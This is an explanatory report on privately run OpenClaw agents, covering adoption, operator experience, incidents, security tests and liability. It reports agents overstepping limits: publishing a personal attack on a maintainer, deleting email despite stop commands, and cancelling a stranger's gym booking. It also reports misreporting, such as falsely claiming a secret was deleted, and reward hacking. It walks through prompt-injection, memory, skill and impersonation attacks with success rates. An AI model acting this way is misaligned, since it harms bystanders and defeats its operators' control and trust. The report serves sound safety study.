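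On a cautious reading, tens of thousands of installations were open to the internet in early February, and possibly more than 100,000 by the end of March. Several times as many people could be running agents that scanners can't reach. The evidence is not strong enough to support a total in the millions.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook shows how much the number of agents can differ from the number of people running them. Matt Schlicht launched it in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style social network where agents post and humans can only read. He said his own OpenClaw agent had built the site. Within 72 hours, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

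Weidener and colleagues recount that researchers at the security company Wiz then found about 17,000 human owners behind those accounts, or an average of 88 agents per person. The site did not limit how fast an agent could create accounts, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands.

Far fewer agents posted than registered. Riegler and Gautam collected 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours, according to Weidener and colleagues. If the collection was complete, at most one registered agent in 76 had posted. Cryptocurrency promotion and trading made up 19.3% of the content. A larger collection, by Manik and Wang, contained posts and comments from 14,490 agents, close to the number of owners.

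Some of Moltbook's supposed agents were people. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2026) that the agents' conversations were "mostly performative (and some of it's faked)". A researcher at the security company Tenable took part in the site and concluded that there was no easy way to tell what share of accounts were real agents, humans posing as agents or spam bots. Agents on Moltbook were meant to visit about every four hours, but another study in Weidener and colleagues' review found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts. People prompting their agents by hand could explain this, but so could agents running on different schedules.

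The 17,000 figure leaves out OpenClaw operators who never sent an agent to Moltbook, and it may include people who opened an account there without running an agent.

### What operators write about

The largest body of evidence on what operators want comes from Reddit. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, collected every post and comment they could find that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They found 1,100,308 items, nearly all comments.

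They used a language model to sort this material in two stages. The first kept only posts about the writer's own experience, which left 187,479. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini labelled each post with the main value at stake, from a list of 21 such as privacy or affordability, and the part of the agent concerned. It also recorded whether the writer described the value as met or unmet and, where possible, the consequence for the writer. A post about an unexpected bill, for example, might be labelled affordability (value), resource accounting (part of the agent), unmet, and resource burden (consequence). The final sample had 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 had a consequence label.

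Autonomy and dependability each accounted for about 20% of posts, followed by affordability (14%), careful use of resources (9%) and ease of access for ordinary users (8%). Posts about what the agent could reach, whether its operator could review it and who could use it together made up 28%.

Agents did best on autonomy, which distinguishes them from chatbots, and on the user's own peace of mind. Among posts about these values, 77% described them as met, compared with 47% for dependability and 44% for limits on the agent's reach. Writers were more pleased with the time they saved than with the quality of the work. Some kept giving their agent more access, and one was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

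Cost accounting had the worst record of any part of the agent, with only 35% of the 9,483 posts about it describing the value as met. Writers objected more to unexpected spending than to high prices. One found they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day" (Sonnet is one of Anthropic's paid models). The share of posts describing the value as met was 29% when the consequence was work spent supervising the agent, and 11% when it was exposure to risk. In the excerpts on risk that the researchers read closely, people mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered.

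Those low figures need careful reading because the study defined risk exposure as harm that a post reported or clearly anticipated, and such a post will rarely describe a value as met. The 11% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents cause trouble. The comparison between autonomy and limits on reach is more useful, because a writer can praise or criticise either.

The labels are also imperfect. Six people checked 400 posts, but they saw the model's labels before deciding, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop the categories. Accuracy was at least 90% on every type of label, but much lower for some of the rarer categories. The researchers couldn't tell which posts came from the same person, so the percentages are shares of posts, not of operators. People who wrote about OpenClaw on Reddit in its first months were probably keener, and perhaps angrier, than those who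 ran it without posting about it.

The study gives mixed support to the argument about markets. Private operators care about limits, and some set them unprompted. One kept the agent on a rented server away from personal files, and another ruled that "nothing sends without a human". But operators write more about getting an agent to work alone, reliably and cheaply. The limits they choose protect their own money and files, and the study has no category for harm to strangers.

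### Errands, code and research

Ma and colleagues sorted posts by value rather than by task, so there are examples of use but no reliable figures for how common each use is. McKerchar, the chief information security officer at Sophos, lists flight check-in, calendars, email and tidying files as typical uses. Reddit users described agents that searched the web, organised scattered notes and offered guest articles to websites. One user had an agent build applications that replaced subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month.

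Some operators put their agents to work on science. Weidener and colleagues built two platforms for this. On ClawdLab, agents form laboratories with assigned roles, criticise each other's claims and submit evidence that outside software can check. Beach.science is less structured, and gives more computing time on models to agents that make progress. Both are research prototypes, so they are better evidence of what an individual's agent could join than of what operators commonly do.

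Hobby and company use are hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues say that OpenClaw had no Fortune 500 customers in April, but the project is free, so companies could use it without being customers. Bitsight matched exposed installations to the owners of the networks they ran on, and found some in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. Most of the installations were in the technology sector, which includes firms that rent out servers, so many of those probably belonged to private individuals.

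### The wave in China and the months since

In March, growth shifted to China, where the media called it the "lobster craze", after the claw in OpenClaw's name. Li and colleagues report that web traffic from China rose by 1,436% in a month. CyberDesserts cites press reports of mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, and of local governments there and in Wuxi subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw. Chinese technology companies released their own versions, including Tencent's ClawPro, which added the access controls that businesses expect.

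On 11 March the Chinese government restricted state enterprises and agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices, and bank employees had to declare existing installations for a security review. The rules covered personal phones only if they were connected to a company network. At the end of the month, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu's clouds hosted about half of the installations CyberDesserts counted. Alibaba alone hosted about 12,000, compared with roughly 6,500 in Censys's January count, so use outside the state sector seems to have kept growing.

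Interest among newcomers then fell. OpenClaw gained about 4,000 stars a day in the first three weeks of March and fewer than 1,000 a day afterwards. Ma and colleagues put the total at more than 370,000 in August, which implies roughly 100 a day since late April. The rate is approximate because both totals are rounded down. Part of the slowdown may be due to people moving to alternatives. By late April, four independent rewrites of OpenClaw, including NanoClaw, had about 124,500 stars between them.

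The rush of new users had clearly passed by summer, but the number who stayed is unknown. A slower rise in stars doesn't mean that existing operators have stopped. Some of the Reddit users whose agents kept failing switched models or gave the agents easier work instead of uninstalling them, and the size of the OpenClaw 2.0 release shows that development was still busy in August. CyberDesserts' scan from the end of March is too old to show whether more or fewer agents are running now.

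## What harm have privately run agents done?

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The case has a long public record, and the agent's operator later gave an account of it. Reports of other cases are shorter and rely more on a single person's account.

### The rejected code and the attack

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh is one of its maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes go into it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the incident, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib, like many open-source projects, had been receiving large amounts of poor AI-written code. Matplotlib therefore required each change to have a human behind it who could show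 that they understood it.

On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one command with a faster equivalent in three places. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a partial copy of the request, lists a 36% fall in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The agent took this figure from the project's existing discussion of the problem, where a second test had shown a 24% gain. The maintainers had labelled the work as a good first task for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the request with a short comment, reproduced in a Lemmy post, that the account's own website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the task was for human contributors.

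The agent kept a log of what it did next. According to Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), it searched GitHub for Shambaugh's earlier work and found at least seven speed improvements of his that matplotlib had accepted, including one of 25%. It then wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on its own website and linked to it under the closed request. One of the lessons in the agent's log reads "Research is weaponizable". The post, about 1,100 words long, claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh found invented details in it, along with personal information that the agent had looked up elsewhere online.

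The agent later apologised, both under the request and in a new post, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh collected the account's GitHub activity and found one continuous 59-hour block, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack appeared eight hours into that block.

The agent's blog post did not get the code accepted, and Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post. But he spent hours that day writing a reply, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* describes his loss of privacy from going public as tremendous. He was unusually well prepared, having already removed his details from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also recognised the author as an agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger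 might come to his door. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never written, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In the statement that Shambaugh published, they called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, propose the fixes, schedule its own reminders, and blog often so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

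The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. One line of the operator's statement says "I did tell it what to say", but it comes between two denials, so a "not" is probably missing. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

They had also switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing. A provider looking only at its own traffic might have seen ordinary programming, or a request for help with an indignant blog post, but not the events that connected them.

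The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole". The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file. According to a Hacker News comment quoting the operator, the operator could not say which model had added or changed the combative lines, and blamed some of the drift on the agent's time on Moltbook.

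### Three explanations

Shambaugh puts the probability at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions or approval. The agent researched him and produced long posts faster than a person could by hand. Its polished style, full of headings and lists, differs from the operator's misspelt prose, and its posts use straight apostrophes while the operator's statement uses curly ones. A troll would have had little reason to apologise and then attack nobody else. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the website.

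Within that 75%, Shambaugh leaves open how the soul file became combative. The operator may have written it roughly as it is, since the spelling in "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human. Or the agent may have rewritten it over time, which OpenClaw's default file encourages, and many of the lines read like a model's work. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two.

Shambaugh thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or foresaw and approved it. The operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and could have made up the whole statement. They could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and the only public logs are of its actions on GitHub. They may have wanted attention. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off, though he suspects opportunists with no link to the agent.

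The remaining 5% covers the possibility that a human posed as an AI or prompted a chatbot by hand. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind, and he cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

Most of the physical evidence counts against this last explanation. Three nights of regular activity and very fast writing point to software. They do much less to show whether the agent acted unprompted or on instruction, because an operator who sent a single message saying "hit back" would have left the same traces. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but noted that it would also be trivial to make one do it. The case for an unprompted attack therefore depends heavily on the operator's word, and Shambaugh's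 odds of 75% for it, against 20% for an instructed one, may be too high. On those odds there is still a 95% chance that a real agent, which nobody but its operator had vetted, researched a stranger and published the result.

### Which checks would have caught it

Suppose a company had wanted the same agent and put it through the process that a bank would use.

| Check | What it would have found | Likely effect |
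|---|---|---|
| List of approved actions | An agent that publishes posts nobody has read | Stops the attack, if the company bans publishing or requires approval for it |
| Review by a second team | A personality file that the agent can rewrite | Locks the file, but may pass the wording as harmless |
| Attack testing by an auditor | Possibly nothing | Testers look for leaks and unauthorised payments, and may never reject the agent's code to see what happens |
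| Fresh approval for each new model | Several models from several providers | Ends the casual switching and puts all the calls in one record |
| Logs and monitoring | The attack, soon after publication | Too late to prevent it, but early enough to take it down that day |
| Contract and insurance | A named company with money to lose | Gives Shambaugh somebody to complain to, though he is not a party to either |

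The first check matters most, and it doesn't require predicting how an agent might respond to rejection. An agent does not need a blog to fix bugs. But the operator wanted it to have one, and a company that also wanted one could have approved it. Vetting also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes AI companies' own agents hacking and deceiving in controlled tests.

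As one precaution, the operator ran the agent in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not leak the operator's personal data. A security reviewer would approve of this, but it did not protect Shambaugh.

### When the operator bears the loss

Operators who lose their own files have a reason to be more careful next time, but they may be unaffected when a stranger bears the loss.

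Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, suffered the best-known loss by an operator. In posts that Willison reproduced on 23 February 2026, she says she asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and that it kept running commands while she sent three messages telling it to stop, the last at 6:03. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

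Yue's instruction not to act had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the framework shortens a conversation that is too long for the model to process. Compaction removed her instruction. She called this a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. A login that let the agent only read mail would have prevented it from deleting any, however long the conversation became.

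The screenshots support Yue's account of the deletion and her attempts to stop it. The explanation of why it happened is her own diagnosis, though a plausible one. The reported loss grew as the story was repeated. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts it at hundreds of emails, while a speaker at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona said the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The commands in the screenshots moved emails to the trash if they were from before 15 February and not on a list to keep, so some may have been recoverable.

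An OpenClaw agent run by Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for dates for their operators, and began screening candidates. *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, says that Luo had not asked for this and thought the profile misrepresented him. The evidence that he did not ask for a dating profile is his own word. He had told the agent to join Moltbook "and other platforms", so it may merely have interpreted the instruction more broadly than he meant. He had no matches, and the harm seems to have been slight embarrassment.

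### When a stranger bears it

AFP found a more serious problem on the same site, where the third most wanted profile, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. Chong told AFP that she felt very vulnerable and wanted the profile taken down. AFP identified and interviewed her, so the misuse of her pictures is well established, but it is less clear who was responsible. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that already carried the photographs, because MoltMatch let agents do little more than swipe, match and message. That would mean a person stole the pictures and the agent only operated the dating profile.

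*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) retells a case, reported by Australia's ABC News in August 2026, in which the agent itself acted against a stranger. A man named Andrew asked OpenClaw to book gym classes, and within minutes it found a way to book several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person in first place, whose reservation disappeared.

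Andrew had only asked whether the cancellation was possible, but the agent went ahead and cancelled a stranger's place, which moved him from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to undo this, it replied that it couldn't add the person back, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. Andrew tried to reverse the harm even though he had gained slightly from it and so had no self-interested reason to object.

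Much of this story depends on Andrew's word and on messages from the agent, and agents can misreport what they have done. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which is some reason for caution. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, issued a notice about the case, but the notice cites ABC's report and does not independently confirm it.

The security company Aikido provided better support by building a mock gym website with the same weaknesses and giving the job to OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, the model from the original case. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent got round the booking limit in nine of ten runs, and that in five of those it did so after the user's first message. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) notes that it cancelled another member's booking in two runs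 and expressed regret in one of them. The experiment makes Andrew's story easy to believe, though it can't confirm what happened at his gym.

### ChaosGPT

None of these operators is known to have wanted to hurt anyone. In April 2023, days after AutoGPT appeared, an anonymous operator ran it in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT, with the goals of destroying humanity and gaining power over the world. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, noted the Soviet Tsar Bomba, tried to recruit a second AI agent, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter, but nothing came of these efforts.

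ChaosGPT failed because its model could not carry out a long plan, and its goal was so far beyond its abilities that it never took a first practical step. No buyer or auditor blocked it. The agents of 2026 did more damage with harmless goals, because they could finish what they started and the steps were easy, such as publishing a post or canceling a booking. ChaosGPT is therefore poor evidence of what a malicious operator could do with a current model.

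### How often does this happen?

Case reports can't show how much harm privately run agents have done, because the share of cases that reporters hear about is unknown. Even the number of operators is a guess. Suppose 100,000 people were running agents and four harmful cases reached the press. There were eight cases in total if reporters hear of half of them, but 4,000, or one for every 25 operators, if they hear of one in a thousand.

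Probably only a small share of the harm to strangers becomes public. Shambaugh knew what an agent was and had the time and skill to investigate one. The person at the top of the gym's waiting list may have noticed only that a reservation had vanished. AI Incident Database's *Gym members* dates that event to 30 April, and the public learned of it more than three months later, through the operator's account. Yue's lost emails drew close to 10 million views largely because of her job. Thousands of less prominent people could have lost emails the same way without making the news.

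Reports can also overstate the harm agents have done. People invent stories about agents, and public databases of AI incidents can repeat mistakes in press coverage. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in one such database, states that the agent used a real person's photographs to make a fake profile, but Chun thought a human had done this. Counting entries like this one measures how much press attention incidents receive.

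Repeated experiments can give a rate for one situation. Aikido's two cancellations in ten runs are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56% for that model on that website. Estimating how many people were harmed would also require knowing how often private operators send agents to websites with such flaws, and nobody has collected that data.

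## How secure are these agents when tested?

Several teams of researchers tested OpenClaw in 2026 by attacking it. Unlike reporters waiting for accidents, they could count every attempt, including those that failed.

The abilities that make a personal agent useful also make it hard to secure. Simon Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. If an agent reads private email and strangers' web pages but can't send anything, an attacker may fool it and still learn nothing. But an agent that finds the receipt for a father's iPad and messages the answer to a brother needs all three. The trifecta explains data theft better than damage, since an agent can delete files without sending anything.

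Prompt injection is the usual way to exploit the combination. For example, an operator might ask for a shopping list based on an online recipe for lentil soup, and the page's author might have added a line telling AI assistants to put a pineapple on every list. The framework sends the model the request and the page as one block of text. If the model treats the added line as an instruction, it puts a pineapple on the operator's list.

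Pirch and colleagues compare this with a problem that operating systems reduced by marking parts of a computer's memory as data, which the processor must never run as instructions. Language models have no reliable equivalent, so the researchers want software outside the model to enforce limits.

A model that usually spots planted instructions may still be unsafe, because an attacker can try again. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. About 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker with that success rate would have about an even chance of getting through within 20 tries. Those models are long out of date, but repeated attempts also improve an attacker's chances against newer ones.

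### Tampering with memory, character and skills

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw on a Mac mini to Gmail, the computer's files and the payment service Stripe (in test mode, so no money moved). They wrote 12 attack scenarios, six in which the agent would leak private data, such as customer records or a passport scan, and six in which it would do something hard to undo, such as issue refunds or delete email. An attack counted as a success only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

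The researchers first tried the harmful requests on an untouched agent. They then tampered with its memory, with the files that describe its character and its owner, or with its skills. For example, a false note in the memory might describe mass refunds as an established habit, so that a later request for the usual refunds looked routine. In most cases they made the request in a separate session, to test whether the tampering lasted. They tested each model on 88 cases and ran each case five times.

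| What the researchers tampered with | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Character and owner files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

These rates apply once an attacker has reached the agent. Wang and colleagues sent it the false notes as messages and installed the bad skills themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real attacker would get that far. They also designed every case by hand to look plausible. An agent that reads only its owner's messages would be much harder to reach than one that browses the web.

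The choice of model made a large difference when the harmful request was in a skill's written instructions. Sonnet 4.5 carried it out in 75% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 3%. When the harm was in the skill's program code, agents using either model ran it every time without reading it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the code first and refused, so it ran the harmful code in 77% of runs. Newer models may well resist planted text better than the models tested, but that doesn't protect against code they run without reading.

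Wang and colleagues also tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5. The best was a security skill with a checklist for the agent to go through before it acted. It cut the success rate of attacks through memory from 89% to 18%, and of attacks through the character and owner files from 85% to 9%. Attacks through skills still worked 64% of the time. After installing the security skill, the operator also had to make the agent load the checklist at the start of each session.

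In another test, the researchers told all four models to wait for the owner's approval before changing the memory or character files. False notes then got in 5% of the time, down from 87%, but the agents also made only about 6% of legitimate updates, down from 100%. Wang and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between safety and learning. That seems a little strong to me, since an owner could still approve the legitimate updates, though they would have to spend some time reviewing them.

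### Twenty researchers and six agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents deal with people. They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines and gave them email, the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

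Many of the successful attacks needed no technical skill. One agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number that was in an email, then handed over the whole email, which also contained a bank account number and medical details. Another gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who claimed to be in a hurry, followed by the text of nine that had nothing to do with the stranger. An agent recognised an impostor in one conversation but obeyed the same person in a new one, where it had no record of the first, and deleted its own memory and configuration files.

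One agent agreed to delete a confidential email for someone who was not its owner. It had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner could still see the message in the mailbox and had to set up the agent's email again.

Other results were less serious than they sound. Two agents instructed to answer each other kept talking for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens. A single heartbeat can use more than that when it includes a long conversation.

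The agents did better against recognizable attacks. One refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text, in a picture and in fake system settings. The failures came more from misjudging who was asking and what a polite request would lead to. An attack filter wouldn't necessarily prevent these failures, because a request like "please forward me that email" isn't worded suspiciously.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, not to measure how often they happen, so the study gives no failure rate. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and a real attacker could be just as persistent.

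### Ordinary software flaws

OpenClaw also has the kinds of bugs found in any large, quickly written program. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) sorted 470 security advisories (notices that each describe a flaw) from 31 January to 15 April 2026. The gateway accounted for 121, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity flaws. Another 119 concerned the chat channels, where OpenClaw often recognised people by details they could change, and 77 concerned the filter that decides which commands may run.

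Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads, but this doesn't make prompt injection a minor problem. The count mostly reflects the part that OpenClaw's developers can fix, because an advisory usually describes a mistake that a programmer can correct. When a model follows planted text, there is no single line of code to correct.

Flaws can also be more dangerous together than their individual ratings suggest. Suwansathit and colleagues found three in OpenClaw, each of moderate or high severity, that someone without a login could combine to run programs on the operator's computer. They blame a design in which each part of OpenClaw applies its own rules about whom to trust, so fixing one part leaves other combinations of flaws open to attack.

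Published totals depend on what people count. Li and colleagues cite more than 100 advisories over five months and more than 10 entries in CVE, the public register of software flaws. Pirch and colleagues give over 100 CVE entries, 5 of them critical. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) uses GitHub's advisory data, which listed 602 advisories for OpenClaw by 15 May. This is the best of these totals because it comes directly from where the project publishes its advisories. But it partly reflects how hard people were looking for flaws, and a program with three advisories may have had no one examining it.

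Researchers could identify the code change that fixed the flaw in 472 of the 602 cases, so OpenClaw's developers were clearly responding. But a fix protects only operators who install it, and nobody checks that people at home do, whereas a company can make its staff update. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders could take over more than 15,000 exposed installations through flaws that were already public.

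### Skills from strangers

An operator can also install malicious instructions without knowing it. OpenClaw trusts the instructions in any skill it loads, and operators can get skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offered over a million skills for this type of agent by May 2026.

VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February. Wang and colleagues also cite counts of 341 malicious skills from the security company Koi Security and 1,467 malicious payloads from another, Snyk. A payload is the harmful part of a skill, so Snyk's figure isn't necessarily a count of skills. The total of a million skills is later and covers several marketplaces, so dividing a few hundred by it wouldn't give a reliable share. How many people installed the malicious skills matters more than how many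 there were, because one popular skill could do more damage than 300 that nobody downloads.

Checking skills automatically is difficult. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one malicious skill that worked through the model's instructions and never passed through OpenClaw's command filter. Pirch and colleagues got a malicious skill past OpenClaw's security audit, which looks for risky code, because the audit detected one dangerous construct only when it was written in one particular way. They installed the skill themselves, so their test doesn't cover any screening by the marketplace.

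Wang and colleagues recommend sandboxes, monitoring while the code runs, and code signing, which lets a computer verify who published a program. A signature would help an operator avoid impostors, but it wouldn't show that the publisher was honest. A bank's list of approved tools solves more of the problem because somebody has to justify each addition.

### Other designs and company agents

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four self-hosted agents with recommended settings. They used the same open-weight model, Qwen 3.5, for all four and reset the machine before each attempt. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

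| Agent | Approach | Attacks that worked | Attacks that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw | 11 | 16 |
| Nanobot | Very little code | 7 | 15 |
| IronClaw | Security first | 7 | 12 |

Since the model was the same, the differences come from the software and its settings. Nanobot did about as well as IronClaw, even though it is designed mainly to be small. This is partly because the researchers turned on a sandbox, as Nanobot's documentation recommends. None of the four agents could stop an attacker from reading other users' data or getting the agent to send messages it shouldn't.

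Safer designs were therefore available for free, but most hobbyists were more interested in OpenClaw. It had about 366,000 GitHub stars in May, while IronClaw had about 12,000. Stars only measure attention, and OpenClaw came out two months earlier, but a thirtyfold gap gives little sign that private operators put isolation first. OpenClaw variants also aren't always safer. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded on a variant called QClaw, including 86% of attempts to get passwords and keys.

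Agents that companies build have similar problems. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran on commercial agents in 2025. The first agent helped programmers fix bugs. Anyone who could file a bug report could include instructions that the agent read but human reviewers couldn't see, and use them to run programs on the host's servers. The agent's developers had assumed that a user who started it consented to everything it did. The second product let customers build their own chatbots, but it isolated their code so poorly that one customer could find data left behind by another.

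These two products show that formal development and review can miss basic flaws, so passing procurement is weaker evidence that an agent is safe. Two products are too few to show that company agents are as insecure as OpenClaw. The companies had a team that looked for flaws and reported them privately to the developers. OpenClaw depends more on volunteers and academics, though its fame has brought it a lot of free scrutiny.

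### The model the operator picks

An agent can also behave badly when nobody is attacking it. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards that includes a test of reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

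InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. The test used only 25 scenarios, so the gap between 0.8% and 4.1% may not mean much, but the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% surely does. An operator can switch from one of the Claude models to Gemini 3.8 Flash by changing a setting, perhaps to save money.

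These percentages don't show how often household errands will go wrong, because Gray Swan was looking for shortcuts, while booking a dentist may offer none and usually has no score to inflate. An OpenClaw agent also has a memory, a character file and skills that could make its conduct better or worse. The storage case does resemble the gym booking, in which an agent pursued its operator's goal at a stranger's expense. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes work. This is plausible, but the cheating rates alone don't establish it.

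Rates from different testers aren't interchangeable. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule, and it uses another model to find such cases. It treats its results as minimum estimates because the second model can miss some cases.

The model can also fail its owner in less obvious ways. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent using Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an unexplained error when a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai.

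### The maintainers' reply

OpenClaw's maintainers could reply that the software is for people who understand the risk. One of them implied this by warning people who couldn't use a command line not to use it. They could also say that some of the attacks are unfair tests of a personal assistant with one trusted user. In 11 of the 16 attacks by Pirch and colleagues, the attacker could already message the agent. An operator who lets nobody else message the agent avoids those attacks as tested, but not the other five, which came through skills.

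Understanding the risk doesn't make an agent secure. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* belonged to AI researchers, and Summer Yue worked on AI safety when her agent deleted her email. Pirch and colleagues argue that securing these agents takes detailed knowledge that an average user can't be expected to have. An operator who knowingly accepts the risk can also expose other people to it. After the two-week study, a member of Shapira's team posed as an agent's owner and got it to email its contacts a made-up accusation against a named person.

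The defaults have improved only partly. The July change to unanswered approval requests helps only operators who have turned approvals on. The sandbox is still off by default, and Pirch and colleagues trace five of their 16 successful attacks to that setting. They ran their tests before OpenClaw 2.0, so some of the other 11 attacks may no longer work.

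## Who is liable, and does liability make a private operator careful?

A stranger harmed by somebody's agent has no contract with the operator and no say in how the operator set it up, but can still sue. The prospect of a lawsuit is the only market constraint that needs no buyer, auditor or insurer, so in principle it applies to a hobbyist as fully as to a bank.

Most private people are liable only for fault, so an injured person has to show that whoever harmed them was careless (negligence) or intended the harm. Manufacturers of defective products often face strict liability and pay even if they took every reasonable precaution.

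### Europe exempts private use and most free software

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on "deployers", meaning anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity" (consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). A hobbyist whose agent sorts the family's email therefore has none of a deployer's duties, but a freelancer who runs the same software on a client's work can't use the exemption.

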